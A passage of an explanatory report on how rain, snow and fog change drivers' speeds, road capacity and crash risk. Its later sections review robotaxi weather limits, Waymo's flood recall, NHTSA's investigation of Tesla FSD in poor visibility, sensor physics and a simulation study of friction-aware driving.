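Average headway is a better measure of how drivers behave when a road is full, because most of them are then following another vehicle. Dividing 3,600 by a lane's capacity, the most vehicles it can carry per hour, gives the shortest average headway in seconds that traffic can sustain.

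To estimate capacity, FHWA used detector data from Baltimore, Minneapolis–St Paul and Seattle, in five-minute averages. The method starts from the identity

q = k·u

where q is flow in vehicles per hour, k is density in vehicles per kilometre and u is average speed. On an almost empty road, drivers travel at the free-flow speed. As density rises, flow rises too, until it reaches capacity. Beyond that point speed falls faster than density grows, so flow declines, and it reaches zero when traffic stands still.

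The researchers removed periods with crashes or other incidents, grouped the rest by weather, and fitted a Van Aerde curve to each group. Rakha and colleagues fitted the same model to drivers on ice. For a motorway in Minneapolis–St Paul, the fitted free-flow speed was 106 km/h, and capacity was 2,041 vehicles per hour in each lane, reached at 85 km/h. That corresponds to 24 vehicles per kilometre and an average headway of 1.8 seconds.

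An adjustment factor is the value in bad weather divided by the value in clear weather. FHWA found that the factor for free-flow speed drops to 0.98 as soon as rain begins and to 0.94 at 16 millimetres an hour. In snow, it drops to 0.90 immediately and to 0.85 at 3.5 millimetres an hour.

Other researchers estimate capacity from the highest flows they observe. In Virginia, Smith and colleagues (2004) averaged the top 5 percent of flows in each kind of weather. According to FHWA, they found capacity 4 to 10 percent lower in light rain and 25 to 30 percent lower in heavy rain. With this method, low demand can look like low capacity. If heavy rain never coincided with rush hour, the highest flows in heavy rain would be low even if the road could have carried more.

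### Indiana, Los Angeles and the Highway Capacity Manual

*Impact of Rain Intensity on Interstate Traffic Speeds Using Connected Vehicle Data* reports that the average speed of the connected cars in Indiana fell by 1.9 percent in slight rain, 4.2 percent in moderate rain, 5.0 percent in heavy rain and 8.4 percent in very heavy rain. The last figure supported the SHRP2 results. Drivers' speeds also varied more as rain grew heavier. The range covering the middle half of speeds widened from 13 km/h without rain to 20 km/h in very heavy rain.

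Wind may also matter. In one storm in July 2021, southbound drivers heading into the wind slowed far more than northbound drivers on the same stretch. The researchers excluded roadworks and congestion caused by incidents, so their averages reflect drivers' own responses more closely than the Florida averages, which may include queues.

Dhaliwal, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of rain on freeway traffic in Southern California*, combined loop detectors and rain gauges around Los Angeles, where rain is rare. They found larger losses:

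| Rain | Free-flow speed | Speed at capacity | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | −5.7% | −6.9% | −8.7% |
| Medium | −11.7% | −12.3% | −17.4% |
| Heavy | −10.2% | −11.9% | −15.3% |

Heavy rain reduced capacity slightly less than medium rain did, which may be chance in a place with so few storms. Dhaliwal and colleagues also interpret longer headways in rain as a sign of caution. That interpretation has better support at capacity, provided that enough people were driving to fill the road. A 15.3 percent loss of capacity lengthens the average headway by 18 percent, for example from 1.8 to 2.1 seconds.

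The distance between successive front bumpers, though, grew by only about 4 percent in heavy rain, because speed at capacity fell by 11.9 percent. It grew by about 6 percent in medium rain and about 2 percent in light rain. Drivers in full lanes increased the time between vehicles mainly by slowing down, and stayed nearly as close to the vehicle ahead as before.

American engineers usually take their weather factors from the Highway Capacity Manual. *Factors Affecting Travel Time Reliability*, a guidance page from the Texas transportation department (TxDOT), reproduces the factors in the current seventh edition. In each row, the first factor is for a road with a free-flow speed of 89 km/h (55 mph) and the second is for one with a free-flow speed of 121 km/h (75 mph).

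| Weather | Definition | Capacity factor |
|---|---|---|
| Medium rain | 2.5–6.4 mm/h | 0.94–0.90 |
| Heavy rain | over 6.4 mm/h | 0.89–0.82 |
| Light snow | up to 1.3 mm/h | 0.97–0.95 |
| Heavy snow | over 12.7 mm/h | 0.80–0.72 |
| Low visibility | 0.8–1.6 km | 0.90 |
| Very low visibility | 0.4–0.8 km | 0.88 |
| Minimal visibility | under 0.4 km | 0.90 |

An engineer multiplies the clear-weather capacity by the factor. Speed has its own factors, which are closer to 1. With a free-flow speed of 105 km/h (65 mph), the manual's heavy-rain factor is 0.93 for speed and 0.86 for capacity. The Texas page repeats the capacity factors where the speed factors belong, so anyone who used them for speed here would reduce it by 14% instead of 7%.

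The visibility factors barely change between light and thick fog, and the thickest fog reduces capacity less than fog in the middle visibility class. According to FHWA, the manual's 2000 edition noted that no study had measured the effect of fog on capacity. The current factors are probably still based on little data.

### Why the estimates differ

The sources disagree partly because they define rain classes differently. Rain of 5 millimetres an hour is medium in the Highway Capacity Manual but light in the Virginia study, whose light class ran up to 6.4 millimetres an hour. FHWA's curve puts heavy rain at 16 millimetres an hour. Peng and colleagues put all rain into one class, so their figure of 12.4 km/h depends on how hard it rained during those 62 hours.

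Averaging over time also makes the effect of a cloudburst look weaker. Rain that falls at 40 millimetres an hour for 12 minutes and then stops averages 8 millimetres over the hour, which is the threshold for very heavy rain in the Indiana study. Downing, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Using Probe Data Analytics for Assessing Freeway Speed Reductions During Rain Events*, avoided this by combining radar images taken every two minutes with minute-by-minute speeds on Interstate 65 in Indiana. Speeds dropped by more than 64 km/h (40 mph) only at estimated rates of 30 millimetres an hour or more, and even heavier rain did not make the drops larger.

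Those figures describe the worst moments on the road, because Downing and colleagues looked only for cases in which traffic slowed to below 80 km/h (50 mph) during rain. They found 39 cases over seven days in June 2018, many of them on neighbouring stretches of road in the same storm. They attributed some of the slowdowns to congestion.

The effect of rain also depends on light and traffic. According to FHWA's review, rain reduced capacity on German motorways by 12 to 47 percent, but the upper end includes the effect of darkness. In daylight, wet roads reduced capacity by 12 to 29 percent. In Toronto, Ibrahim and Hall (1994) found that heavy rain slowed free-flowing traffic by 5 to 6 km/h, and traffic of 2,400 vehicles an hour by 13 to 16 km/h. A detector on a busy road will therefore record a larger response to the same rain than one on a quiet road.

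The Virginia speed data appear to have been capped at the speed limit, so they would understate how much drivers slowed in the rain. If the limit is 105 km/h and drivers slow from 112 to 104, capped data show a drop of 1 km/h instead of 8. This may be why Smith and colleagues found a drop of only 3 to 5 percent, with no significant difference between light and heavy rain.

Ibrahim and Hall also expected regional differences, because drivers vary in how used they are to rain and snow, and roads vary in drainage and ploughing. The large losses in Los Angeles fit this. But the studies differ in how they classify rain, in traffic and in method, so they cannot show how much of the difference comes from the drivers.

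*Novel weather severity classifications based on speed reductions utilizing machine learning techniques* (2025) proposes replacing fixed rainfall limits with classes based on how much traffic slowed. It trains models to predict the class from visibility, wind, road surface and other measurements. These classes could help a road authority decide when to issue a warning. They are less suitable for judging drivers, because a dangerous storm in which nobody slowed down would count as mild.

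## Whether drivers slow down enough

SWOV concludes from the higher crash risk in many kinds of bad weather that drivers adjust too little. Two tests of that conclusion are whether the risk of a crash per kilometre still rises after drivers slow down, and whether they could stop within the distance they can see. Crash risk rises somewhat in rain and much more in snow. In thick fog, the average driver in the American recordings was probably going too fast to stop for a stationary obstacle.

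### Crash risk in rain, snow and fog

Most researchers estimate the risk by comparing matched pairs of periods, such as a snowfall on a Tuesday afternoon and the same hours on the Tuesday before or after. The relative risk is the number of crashes during the snowfall divided by the number in the matched hours, so it is 1 if the weather made no difference.

*Effects of Weather on Traffic Collisions in Edmonton, Canada* (2018) applied this method to three years of police reports, covering 69,301 collisions that damaged only property and 8,196 that injured someone. *Effects of winter precipitation on automobile collisions, injuries, and fatalities* (Black and Mote, 2015) used it in 13 American cities. NCICS, a climate research institute in North Carolina, gives estimates for fatal crashes across the United States.

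| Weather | Place | Outcome | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Edmonton | Damage-only collisions | 1.28 |
| Rain | Edmonton | Injury collisions | 1.37 |
| Snow | Edmonton | Damage-only collisions | 1.90 |
| Snow | Edmonton | Injury collisions | 1.55 |
| Visibility under 200 m | Edmonton | All collisions | 3.40 |
| Snow, sleet or freezing rain | 13 US cities | All crashes | 1.19 |
| Snow, sleet or freezing rain | 13 US cities | Injuries | 1.13 |
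| Light precipitation | United States | Fatal crashes | 1.27 |
| Heavy precipitation | United States | Fatal crashes | 2.46 |

As in the Florida study, matching does not account for people who stay at home because of the weather. The Edmonton researchers had no hourly traffic counts, so they assumed that traffic was the same in both periods, which they acknowledge may understate the risk. They cite a 1972 study by Moore and Cooper in which thick fog reduced traffic by 20 percent while accidents rose by 16 percent, making the risk per vehicle 1.45 times normal (1.16 divided by 0.80). If snow also kept a fifth of Edmonton's traffic off the road, the relative risk of a damage-only collision would be about 2.4 instead of 1.9.

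The weather readings came from an airport about 25 kilometres from the city centre, so some of the "snow" hours were probably dry in the city, which would pull the estimates towards 1. Visibility below 200 metres was rare, and the researchers did not test whether its effect could be due to chance. The source of the weather data also affected the estimates in Black and Villarini's *Effects of methodological decisions on rainfall-related crash relative risk estimates*. Taking the weather from crash reports gave lower estimates than the standard approach, especially in lighter rain.

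A Finnish study of more than 10,000 crashes on 43 main roads accounted for traffic better, by comparing the share of crashes in each kind of weather with the share of traffic in that weather. According to SWOV, the crash risk was more than twice the average in snow and almost one and a half times the average in sleet, but hardly higher in rain. The study measured risk per hour of driving. Slower drivers take longer to cover each kilometre, so the increase per kilometre is somewhat larger.

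Older studies found much larger effects of rain. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Brodsky and Hakkert that put the risk of an injury crash in rain at two to three times the normal level. The Edmonton researchers cite later evidence that the added risk in rain has fallen, partly because of better brakes and tyres, while the added risk in snow has not. Older figures for rain are therefore a poor guide to driving today.

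Severe snowstorms are far more dangerous than the averages suggest. *Risk of death in crashes on Ontario's highways* cites a study of American interstates by Khattak and colleagues, who found 5.86 crashes per million vehicle-kilometres in snowstorms and 0.41 in clear weather, a ratio of about 14. Lighter traffic cannot explain the difference from Edmonton, since even if snow halved the traffic there, adjusting for that would only raise the ratio from 1.90 to 3.8. The type of storm and road probably matter more, as the Edmonton figure includes snowfall as light as the equivalent of a tenth of a millimetre of water an hour.

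The Finnish study also found that bad weather raised the risk more on motorways than on other roads. In Swedish data that SWOV summarises, drivers slowed more on faster roads in rain and snow, by about 5 percent where the limit was 110 km/h and about 2.5 percent where it was 80 km/h. The Finnish result suggests that this extra slowing is not enough.

### More crashes in snow, but milder ones

In Edmonton, snow raised damage-only collisions by 90 percent and injury collisions by 55 percent, so there were about 18 percent fewer injury collisions per damage-only collision than in fair weather. In Black and Mote's figures, there were also about 5 percent fewer injuries per crash in winter precipitation.

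The AAA Foundation's *Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths in Relation to Weather Conditions* (2016) reports that, nationally, bad weather or slippery roads were present in 36.9 percent of winter crashes but accounted for only 30.9 percent of winter injuries. There were therefore 24 percent fewer injuries per crash than in good conditions. In summer, the two shares were almost equal, at 11.5 and 11.6 percent. This seasonal difference is what we would expect if snow and ice make crashes milder, but the comparison does not account for the kinds of road where the crashes happened.

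Lower speed is a likely reason. Drivers in SHRP2 went 17 percent slower in snow, which reduces a car's kinetic energy by 31 percent.

Crashes in fog killed 17.3 people per 1,000, compared with about 4.4 for crashes in all bad weather and road conditions together. After adjusting for other factors linked to severity, the AAA Foundation found 155 percent more deaths per crash in fog than in clear weather. Only 0.4 percent of crashes happened in fog, so fog crashes account for a small share of traffic deaths nationally.

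On Ontario's main motorways, fog and drifting snow were each associated with a higher risk of death once a crash had happened. The idea that snow makes crashes milder may therefore hold on slippery roads but not when blowing snow hides the road.

The number of serious crashes can rise even where each crash is milder. Injury collisions in Edmonton were more frequent in snow than in rain. NCICS estimates the relative risk of a fatal crash in falling precipitation at 1.34 overall, and higher in winter. The regional risk ranged from 1.22 in the Northeast to 1.74 in the Northern Rockies.

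The Edmonton researchers found rain more puzzling, because it raised injury collisions (1.37) slightly more than damage-only ones (1.28). They conclude that drivers do not see rain as a hazard. However, the difference is small, and police reports do not record how dangerous drivers thought the rain was. Drivers could recognise the hazard and still slow down too little.

### Could drivers stop in time?

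SHRP2 drivers averaged 98.9 km/h in near fog with free-flowing traffic. At that speed, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car needs about 96 metres to stop.

The visibility distance in near fog is unknown, but viewers of the videos could see only a few road markings ahead. If the markings repeated every 12 metres, a common spacing on American motorways, a driver who could see five of them could see about 60 metres ahead. Ahmed and colleagues also describe two fog-warning systems that defined dense fog by visibility distance, with a limit of 61 metres in Utah and 91 metres in South Carolina. The table applies the stopping-distance formula to both limits.

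| Visibility distance | Highest speed at which a car could stop | Impact speed of a car travelling at 98.9 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 61 m | 74 km/h | 79 km/h |
| 91 m | 95 km/h | 30 km/h |

The impact speed is for a driver who notices a stationary obstacle as soon as it comes into view. At the shorter distance, the car would hit the obstacle even on a better road surface, because it would need 80 metres to stop with a friction coefficient of 1.0.

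Drivers probably exceeded 95 km/h in about two thirds of the minutes they spent in near fog, judging by the median speed of 100.3 km/h and the standard deviation of 10.4 km/h. Speeds also varied less than on the matched clear trips, so the high average was not due to a few very fast drivers. If visibility was 91 metres or less, the typical driver was going too fast to stop for a stationary obstacle.

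The average driver could have stopped if visibility was more than 96 metres, and it may have been. The camera may have shown less than the driver could see, and an American weather classification from 1949 used the term "near" for any fog with visibility below a quarter of a mile, about 400 metres.

The test is also strict, because most of what drivers come across on a motorway is moving. Under the same assumptions, a driver at 98.9 km/h who catches up with a car doing 60 km/h needs only about 25 metres to match its speed. The danger comes when traffic has stopped. Ahmed and colleagues note that crashes in fog tend to involve several vehicles and usually kill more people.

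They also cite a study by Yan and colleagues of drivers' speed control in fog, in which slowing down in the most dangerous situations did not make drivers less likely to crash but did make their crashes less severe. Drivers can therefore benefit from slowing down even when they do not slow down enough to avoid a collision.

The same formula can show whether drivers slowed enough in rain and snow to make up for the lost grip. Assuming the middle values of Hjelkrem's friction ranges, the SHRP2 drivers would have needed 87 metres to stop on the clear trips matched to heavy rain and 92 metres in heavy rain, so slowing by 8 percent almost made up for the wet road. On a poor wet surface, with a friction coefficient of 0.40, they would have needed 125 metres.

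In snow, by contrast, the drivers slowed by 17 percent but still needed 171 metres to stop, compared with 93 metres on the matched clear trips. Even with the best grip in Hjelkrem's range for snow, they would have needed 137 metres. The true distances are uncertain because the viewers could not measure friction and some of the roads may have been ploughed. Still, the pattern agrees with the Finnish crash data, in which rain hardly raised the risk and snow more than doubled it.

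### Crashes and near-crashes in the American recordings

Video of crashes could show whether the drivers had been going too fast for the weather, but SHRP2 recorded very few suitable crashes. Ahmed and colleagues searched its crash records for weather-related events and checked the videos. They found 16 motorway crashes, with 7 in rain, 9 in clear weather and none in snow or fog. Seven is too few to estimate a crash rate, since a count of 7 is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 3 to 14.

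Near-crashes, in which drivers avoid a crash only by braking or swerving suddenly, were more common. The team found 33 on motorways in rain or sleet and 182 in clear weather. These counts do not show the relative risk either, because the team did not compare them with the distance driven in each kind of weather.

The researchers analysed 30 of the near-crashes in rain and 60 in clear weather, along with about twice as many normal trips. In rain, drivers averaged 56.6 km/h in the near-crashes and 75.5 km/h on the matched normal trips. In clear weather, the averages were 70.5 and 89.0 km/h. Many drivers in the near-crashes were probably braking or in slow traffic, so their lower speeds do not show that they had been cautious. Unusual braking and acceleration began about ten seconds before the critical moment in rain, compared with about five seconds in clear weather.

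A logistic regression gave bad weather an odds ratio of about 3.9 for a near-crash. This figure does not measure how much riskier rain is, because the researchers chose how many near-crashes and normal trips to include from each group, and the proportions in their sample do not reflect those on the road. The model was meant to recognise a near-crash from a car's movements, and it may help with that.

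Druta's *Utilization of SHRP2 NDS Adverse Weather Data to Evaluate Driver’s Behavior* examined crashes and near-crashes in the same recordings, including those on undivided roads. Druta reports that drivers did not slow down as much as expected and were not aware of slippery roads, and that about 45 percent made risky manoeuvres. About 90 percent of the crashes were minor, and few incidents happened in fog.

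Druta's findings on speed are hard to reconcile. Druta lists unsafe speed adjustments as a critical factor, but also concludes that speed and following distance were not major causes of the crashes. Some of the recorded events had nothing to do with the weather, and the recordings contained little data from before each event. The recordings give useful examples of what goes wrong, but are weak evidence about how well drivers in general adapt.

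### Many drivers or a few?

Crash risk can rise in bad weather even if most drivers slow down enough. Suppose 90 percent of drivers slow down enough to keep their risk at its normal level, and 10 percent run ten times the normal risk. The average relative risk is then 1.9, the same as for damage-only collisions during snow in Edmonton. It would also be 1.9 if every driver's risk rose by 90 percent. These two cases call for different remedies, but they can't be distinguished by crash counts.

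In snow, the recorded speeds varied widely and many were above the limit, which gives some support to the idea that a minority of drivers go too fast. But some of these drivers may have been on cleared roads. In near fog, the typical speed was high and speeds varied less than usual, which suggests that drivers in general go too fast.

Sudden changes in the road could also surprise drivers who are normally careful. Druta's finding that drivers were unaware of slippery roads fits this explanation. So does a result from Edmonton, where snow multiplied damage-only run-off-road collisions by 3.36 and rain multiplied them by only 1.09. But a driver who had chosen to go too fast could slide off in the same way, and police reports do not show whether the ice was visible.

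Differences in speed between drivers may also contribute to crashes in fog. *Optimal Variable Speed Limit Control Strategy on Freeway Segments under Fog* (2021) used data from four Californian motorways to predict crashes in fog. A machine-learning method selected visibility, the spread of speeds upstream and several measures of traffic volume as the most useful predictors, but not average speed. This supports the idea that speed differences matter in fog, but average speed may have been left out because the other measures already contained much of the same information.

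Speed differences are a less convincing explanation for crashes in snow. They should mainly cause collisions between vehicles, but in Finland bad weather raised the risk of single-vehicle crashes more than the risk of multi-vehicle crashes. Together with the vehicles leaving the road in Edmonton, this suggests that many drivers in snow were going too fast for the grip they had.

Variable speed limits, which change with the weather or traffic, could help with both problems by slowing traffic and bringing drivers' speeds closer together. Because the limits could do both, a fall in crashes after their introduction would not show which problem had caused the crashes. The Californian researchers tested their fog strategy only in simulation, so their results don't show how real drivers would respond.

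A trial on real roads in Wyoming sent drivers warnings and speed advice through connected vehicles and roadside equipment. According to the US Department of Transportation (2023), the share of vehicles travelling within 10 mph (16 km/h) of the speed limit rose from 58.9 to 66.4 percent. Drivers may therefore respond to better information, but the figure covers all weather and includes no comparison with similar roads outside the trial. A smaller spread of speeds also doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes.

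Such systems can only warn drivers about changes they detect in time. In Wyoming, the average time between road-condition updates fell from 3.9 to 3.2 hours, but a wet road can still freeze between updates. Fog can change even faster. Ahmed and colleagues cite a survey of 566 Florida drivers by Hassan and colleagues, who warned that variable speed limits cannot accurately reflect the safe speed because the thickness of fog changes so often.

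## Automated vehicles in rain, fog and snow: what has been tested

Self-driving taxis (robotaxis) now work on public roads in rain and fog, but there is much less evidence that they can work in snow. *SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats a common claim that most automated driving systems perform well assuming good weather. That is still true of much simulation research, including the paper's own main experiment, in which simulated cars learned to drive entirely on dry asphalt, but it is no longer true of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. According to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), its cars already handled rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and the company was still developing their ability to drive in snow. Since then, flooding has caused Waymo more visible trouble than rain or fog.

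### The operational design domain

The operational design domain of an automated driving system is the set of roads, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. A company might, for example, limit its cars to mapped city streets and to rain below 10 millimetres an hour. The street limit can be checked against a map before a trip, but checking the rain limit requires a forecast, a nearby rain gauge or the car's own sensors, and a cloudburst can start and end within minutes.

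When the weather is outside the car's operating domain, the car can slow down, which shortens its stopping distance and may be enough in moderate fog. It can also pull over and stop. But stopping in a traffic lane in thick fog is dangerous, because the American drivers described earlier were probably going too fast to avoid a stationary car. The company can also keep its cars off certain roads or suspend the service before a storm arrives.

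Handing control to a human works only if someone in the car can take over. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), so its passengers cannot take over driving.

A driver-assistance system needs a driver who watches the road the whole time, notices when the system is struggling and takes over, with or without a warning. Tesla sells one called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and separately runs robotaxis. NHTSA, the road safety agency, treats FSD as driver assistance, whereas NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes the robotaxis as having an automated driving system. The makers of an automated driving system must plan in advance what the car will do if fog blinds it, but with driver assistance the outcome depends largely on whether the driver realises that the system can't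 see.

### Robotaxis in rain, fog and snow

Waymo has expanded into places with heavier rain and colder winters. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In Denver, only selected users could ride at first (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). In October, the company began testing cars without a human driver in downtown Detroit (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*).

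Denver and Detroit both have snowy winters, but a company can operate there and pause its service whenever snow falls, so opening in Denver in September is not evidence that the cars carry passengers in snow. Driving in freezing temperatures is not evidence of this either, because a cold, dry road can have nearly normal grip, unlike one covered in snow.

Waymo's own statement about rain and fog lists the conditions but not their severity. To test the claim, outsiders would need the distance driven in each intensity of rain and range of visibility, along with the crashes, unplanned stops and hours when service was suspended. NHTSA's public documents on the Waymo recall and on Tesla's robotaxis do not give distances driven in each type of weather.

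Less is known about Tesla's robotaxis. NHTSA records that commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs began in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. A month later, it estimated that Tesla had about 1,000 robotaxis, counting both Cybercabs and Model Ys. Neither NHTSA document, one on vehicle certification and the other on alleged speeding near schools, gives weather limits for the cars.

### Flooded roads

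On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* reports that the car ended up in the floodwater.

The sensors had detected the hazard, but the software responded wrongly. On faster roads, it could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, and a car that enters deep water can go out of control. The SHRP2 drivers made a similar but milder mistake in snow, where they slowed down too little for the loss of grip.

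Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the incident and decided four days later to recall 3,791 vehicles, all of which it owns. As a temporary remedy, the company narrowed the cars' operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions in which they are more likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. In May, Waymo was still working on a final remedy.

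This was a sensible precaution, but it makes later incident counts harder to interpret. If the cars encounter fewer flooded roads, the number of flood incidents should fall even if the software responds to water just as it did before. The precaution also relies on predicting where water will collect.

*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets in the city during a storm on 18 November and caused traffic jams. The company paused the service. The April restrictions concerned faster roads, so they may not have applied to these streets. A car that stays out of floodwater protects its passengers but can block the street for others, and cars running the same software may do this in several places at once.

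Waymo suspended service across the San Francisco Bay Area before the next storm, starting at 4 a.m. on 23 November, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The company cited forecasts of a severe storm, exceptionally high tides and official safety advice. City officials had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel, so Waymo did what they were asking of human drivers.

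Earlier that month, California had temporarily banned Waymo's cars from freeways because of other incidents, including one in which three cars entered a construction zone. The ban was unrelated to weather, but while it lasts, the Californian service cannot provide evidence on automated driving on fast roads in fog or rain. Most of the SHRP2 evidence on human drivers comes from such roads.

### How weather affects cameras, lidar and radar

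Fog affects cameras much as it affects human eyes. Drops, dirt or ice on the lens can blur or block the picture, a wet road reflects low sun and headlamps, and snow covers the lane markings.

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. Fog droplets are much larger than the wavelengths of both visible light and the near-infrared light that most lidars use, so fog weakens the two about equally. But a laser pulse has to cross the fog twice, once on the way to the object and once on the way back. If the contrast of a dark car falls as e^(−3d/V), the formula used earlier for human drivers, then the strength of the lidar's reflection, compared with clear air, falls as

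e^(−6d/V)

where d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility distance. The table applies both formulas to fog with 100 metres of visibility.

| Distance to the object | Contrast left for a camera | Lidar reflection left |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 47% | 22% |
| 50 m | 22% | 5% |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.25% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the two sensors, because each loses some objects sooner than others. A lidar may still detect a faint reflection from a number plate after it has lost a pedestrian in dark clothes, and a camera may still detect a car's tail lamps after it has lost the car's outline. Droplets and snowflakes also reflect some of the laser light back to the lidar, which can look like an object close to the car. Software can filter out these false reflections but may also delete real ones.

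Car radar typically uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so fog hardly weakens them. Raindrops are much closer in size to the wavelength, so heavy rain weakens the signal more and adds reflections. Wet snow or ice on the sensor's cover can block the signal. Radar is good at measuring the distance and speed of a vehicle ahead, but its picture is too coarse to show painted lane markings.

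Formulas like these cannot predict how far away a particular car can detect objects, because that also depends on the car's hardware and software. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for the greatest distances at which its sensors can detect and classify an object in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately they measure another vehicle's relative speed in each. If Tesla has no such figures, it must explain how it expects performance to differ from that in ideal conditions.

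### Tesla's driver-assistance system in reduced visibility

NHTSA opened its investigation of FSD on 17 October 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in reduced visibility. By 18 March 2026 the agency had identified nine such crashes, in which one person died and one was injured (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

In mid-2021, Tesla began phasing out radar to rely on cameras alone. It also introduced software to detect when the cameras' view was too poor, which is the main subject of the investigation. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, to assess whether FSD detects that its view has deteriorated and alerts the driver in time to respond.

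In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies described further crashes in similar conditions, in all of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Human drivers in the fog experiments often stayed close to the car ahead to keep it in sight, but a driver who relies on FSD may not know that the system is no longer detecting that car.

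The stopping-distance formula shows why a late alert is of little use. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary vehicle on a dry road, and the driver starts braking 1.5 seconds after an alert. If the alert comes two seconds before the car would hit the vehicle, the car still hits it at about 83 km/h. To stop in time, the driver needs the alert at least 3.1 seconds ahead. With the middle values of Hjelkrem's friction ranges, that rises to 3.7 seconds on a wet road and 7.8 on snow. A driver who has stopped paying attention may take longer than 1.5 seconds to react, and would then need an earlier alert.

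Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time. In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting had solved the problem of glare. When the agency upgraded the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released this technique or which cars had it.

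The nine crashes cannot be turned into a crash rate because the distance driven in fog or glare is unknown. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly mileage of its vehicles by model and driving mode, but not by weather, so even a complete answer would not show how often FSD crashes per kilometre in fog. The true number of crashes may also be higher, because NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

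The investigation also contains little about rain and does not cover slippery roads. The agency is interested in conditions the car cannot clear for itself, such as fog, airborne dust and glare, and notes that wipers may deal with ordinary rain.

The agency's information request of 2 July 2026 requires Tesla to list the conditions in which FSD stays on, those in which it hands control to the driver and those it cannot recognise. For the handovers, Tesla must state how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, and how long after that it takes to issue the alert and to switch off. The agency also asks why a 2024 update changed the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime, which would seem to make the alert easier to miss.

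The agency also asks about drivers' expectations. It quotes Tesla's statement that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk's that it "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether these match what the system can do. The answer matters more for driver assistance than for a robotaxi, because a driver who believes such statements has less reason to take over in snow or fog.

The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, which describes it as the stage that usually precedes a recall. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. As of its July letter, the agency still called the defect "alleged" and had not ordered a recall.

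### Teaching simulated cars about friction

Grip remains a problem even with better sensors, because a camera cannot measure it. In the SceneFactory experiment, published in May 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested whether simulated cars drove more safely when given information about the road surface.

The researchers built their simulated roads from recordings released by Waymo. A neural network learned by trial and error to steer, accelerate and brake on 128 road layouts. The researchers then tested it with 624 vehicles on 64 other layouts. One version trained only on dry roads, while the other spent a tenth of its training on wet roads and received the type of asphalt and the depth of water as inputs.

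The measure of danger was the deceleration a car would need to avoid hitting another,

v²/(2d)

where v is the speed at which the two are closing and d is the gap between them. The researchers took the highest value for each vehicle during its drive and averaged these peaks. The last column of the table gives the hardest braking that the tyres could provide, µg.

| Road | Training | Reached destination | Collided | Average peak braking needed | Limit of the tyres |
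|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, µ = 1.1 | With friction information | 77.2% | 5.1% | 37.1 m/s² | 10.8 m/s² |
| Dry, µ = 1.1 | Dry roads only | 77.9% | 6.3% | 50.2 m/s² | 10.8 m/s² |
| Wet, µ = 0.86 | With friction information | 77.9% | 5.9% | 27.8 m/s² | 8.4 m/s² |
| Wet, µ = 0.86 | Dry roads only | 78.0% | 6.3% | 58.7 m/s² | 8.4 m/s² |

The paper's main safety result is that the average peak required deceleration on the wet road fell from 58.7 to 27.8 m/s². But even the lower figure is more than three times what the tyres could provide, so at its most dangerous moment, the average car in either group could not have avoided the other vehicle by braking alone.

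Yet only about 6 percent of the vehicles collided, so most of these moments must have ended without a collision, perhaps because one car steered clear or the two were passing side by side. The formula also gives very large values at small gaps. A car closing at 5 metres per second must brake at 12.5 m/s² to avoid a collision from a metre away, and at 125 m/s² from 10 centimetres. A few near touches could therefore dominate the average, as could the cars that did collide, because the simulation let them drive on. Nearly as many vehicles collided on the wet road with friction information as without it, about 37 compared with 39.

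Zhu and colleagues suggest that the cars with friction information had learned to brake more gently, but the formula measures how much braking a situation requires, not how hard the car brakes. The experiment also cannot show that the information caused the improvement, because only the cars that received it had practised on wet roads. Those cars also did better on dry roads, where the improvement is harder to attribute to information about water. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need a third group trained on wet roads without the information.

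A second experiment, on dry roads, suggests that success in a simpler simulator can be misleading. Cars trained without realistic tyre and suspension forces reached their destination every time in their own simulator, but only 47.3 percent of the time in the more realistic one. Cars trained in the realistic simulator and tested in the simpler one reached their destination 99.5 percent of the time, though 48.2 percent of them hit another vehicle.

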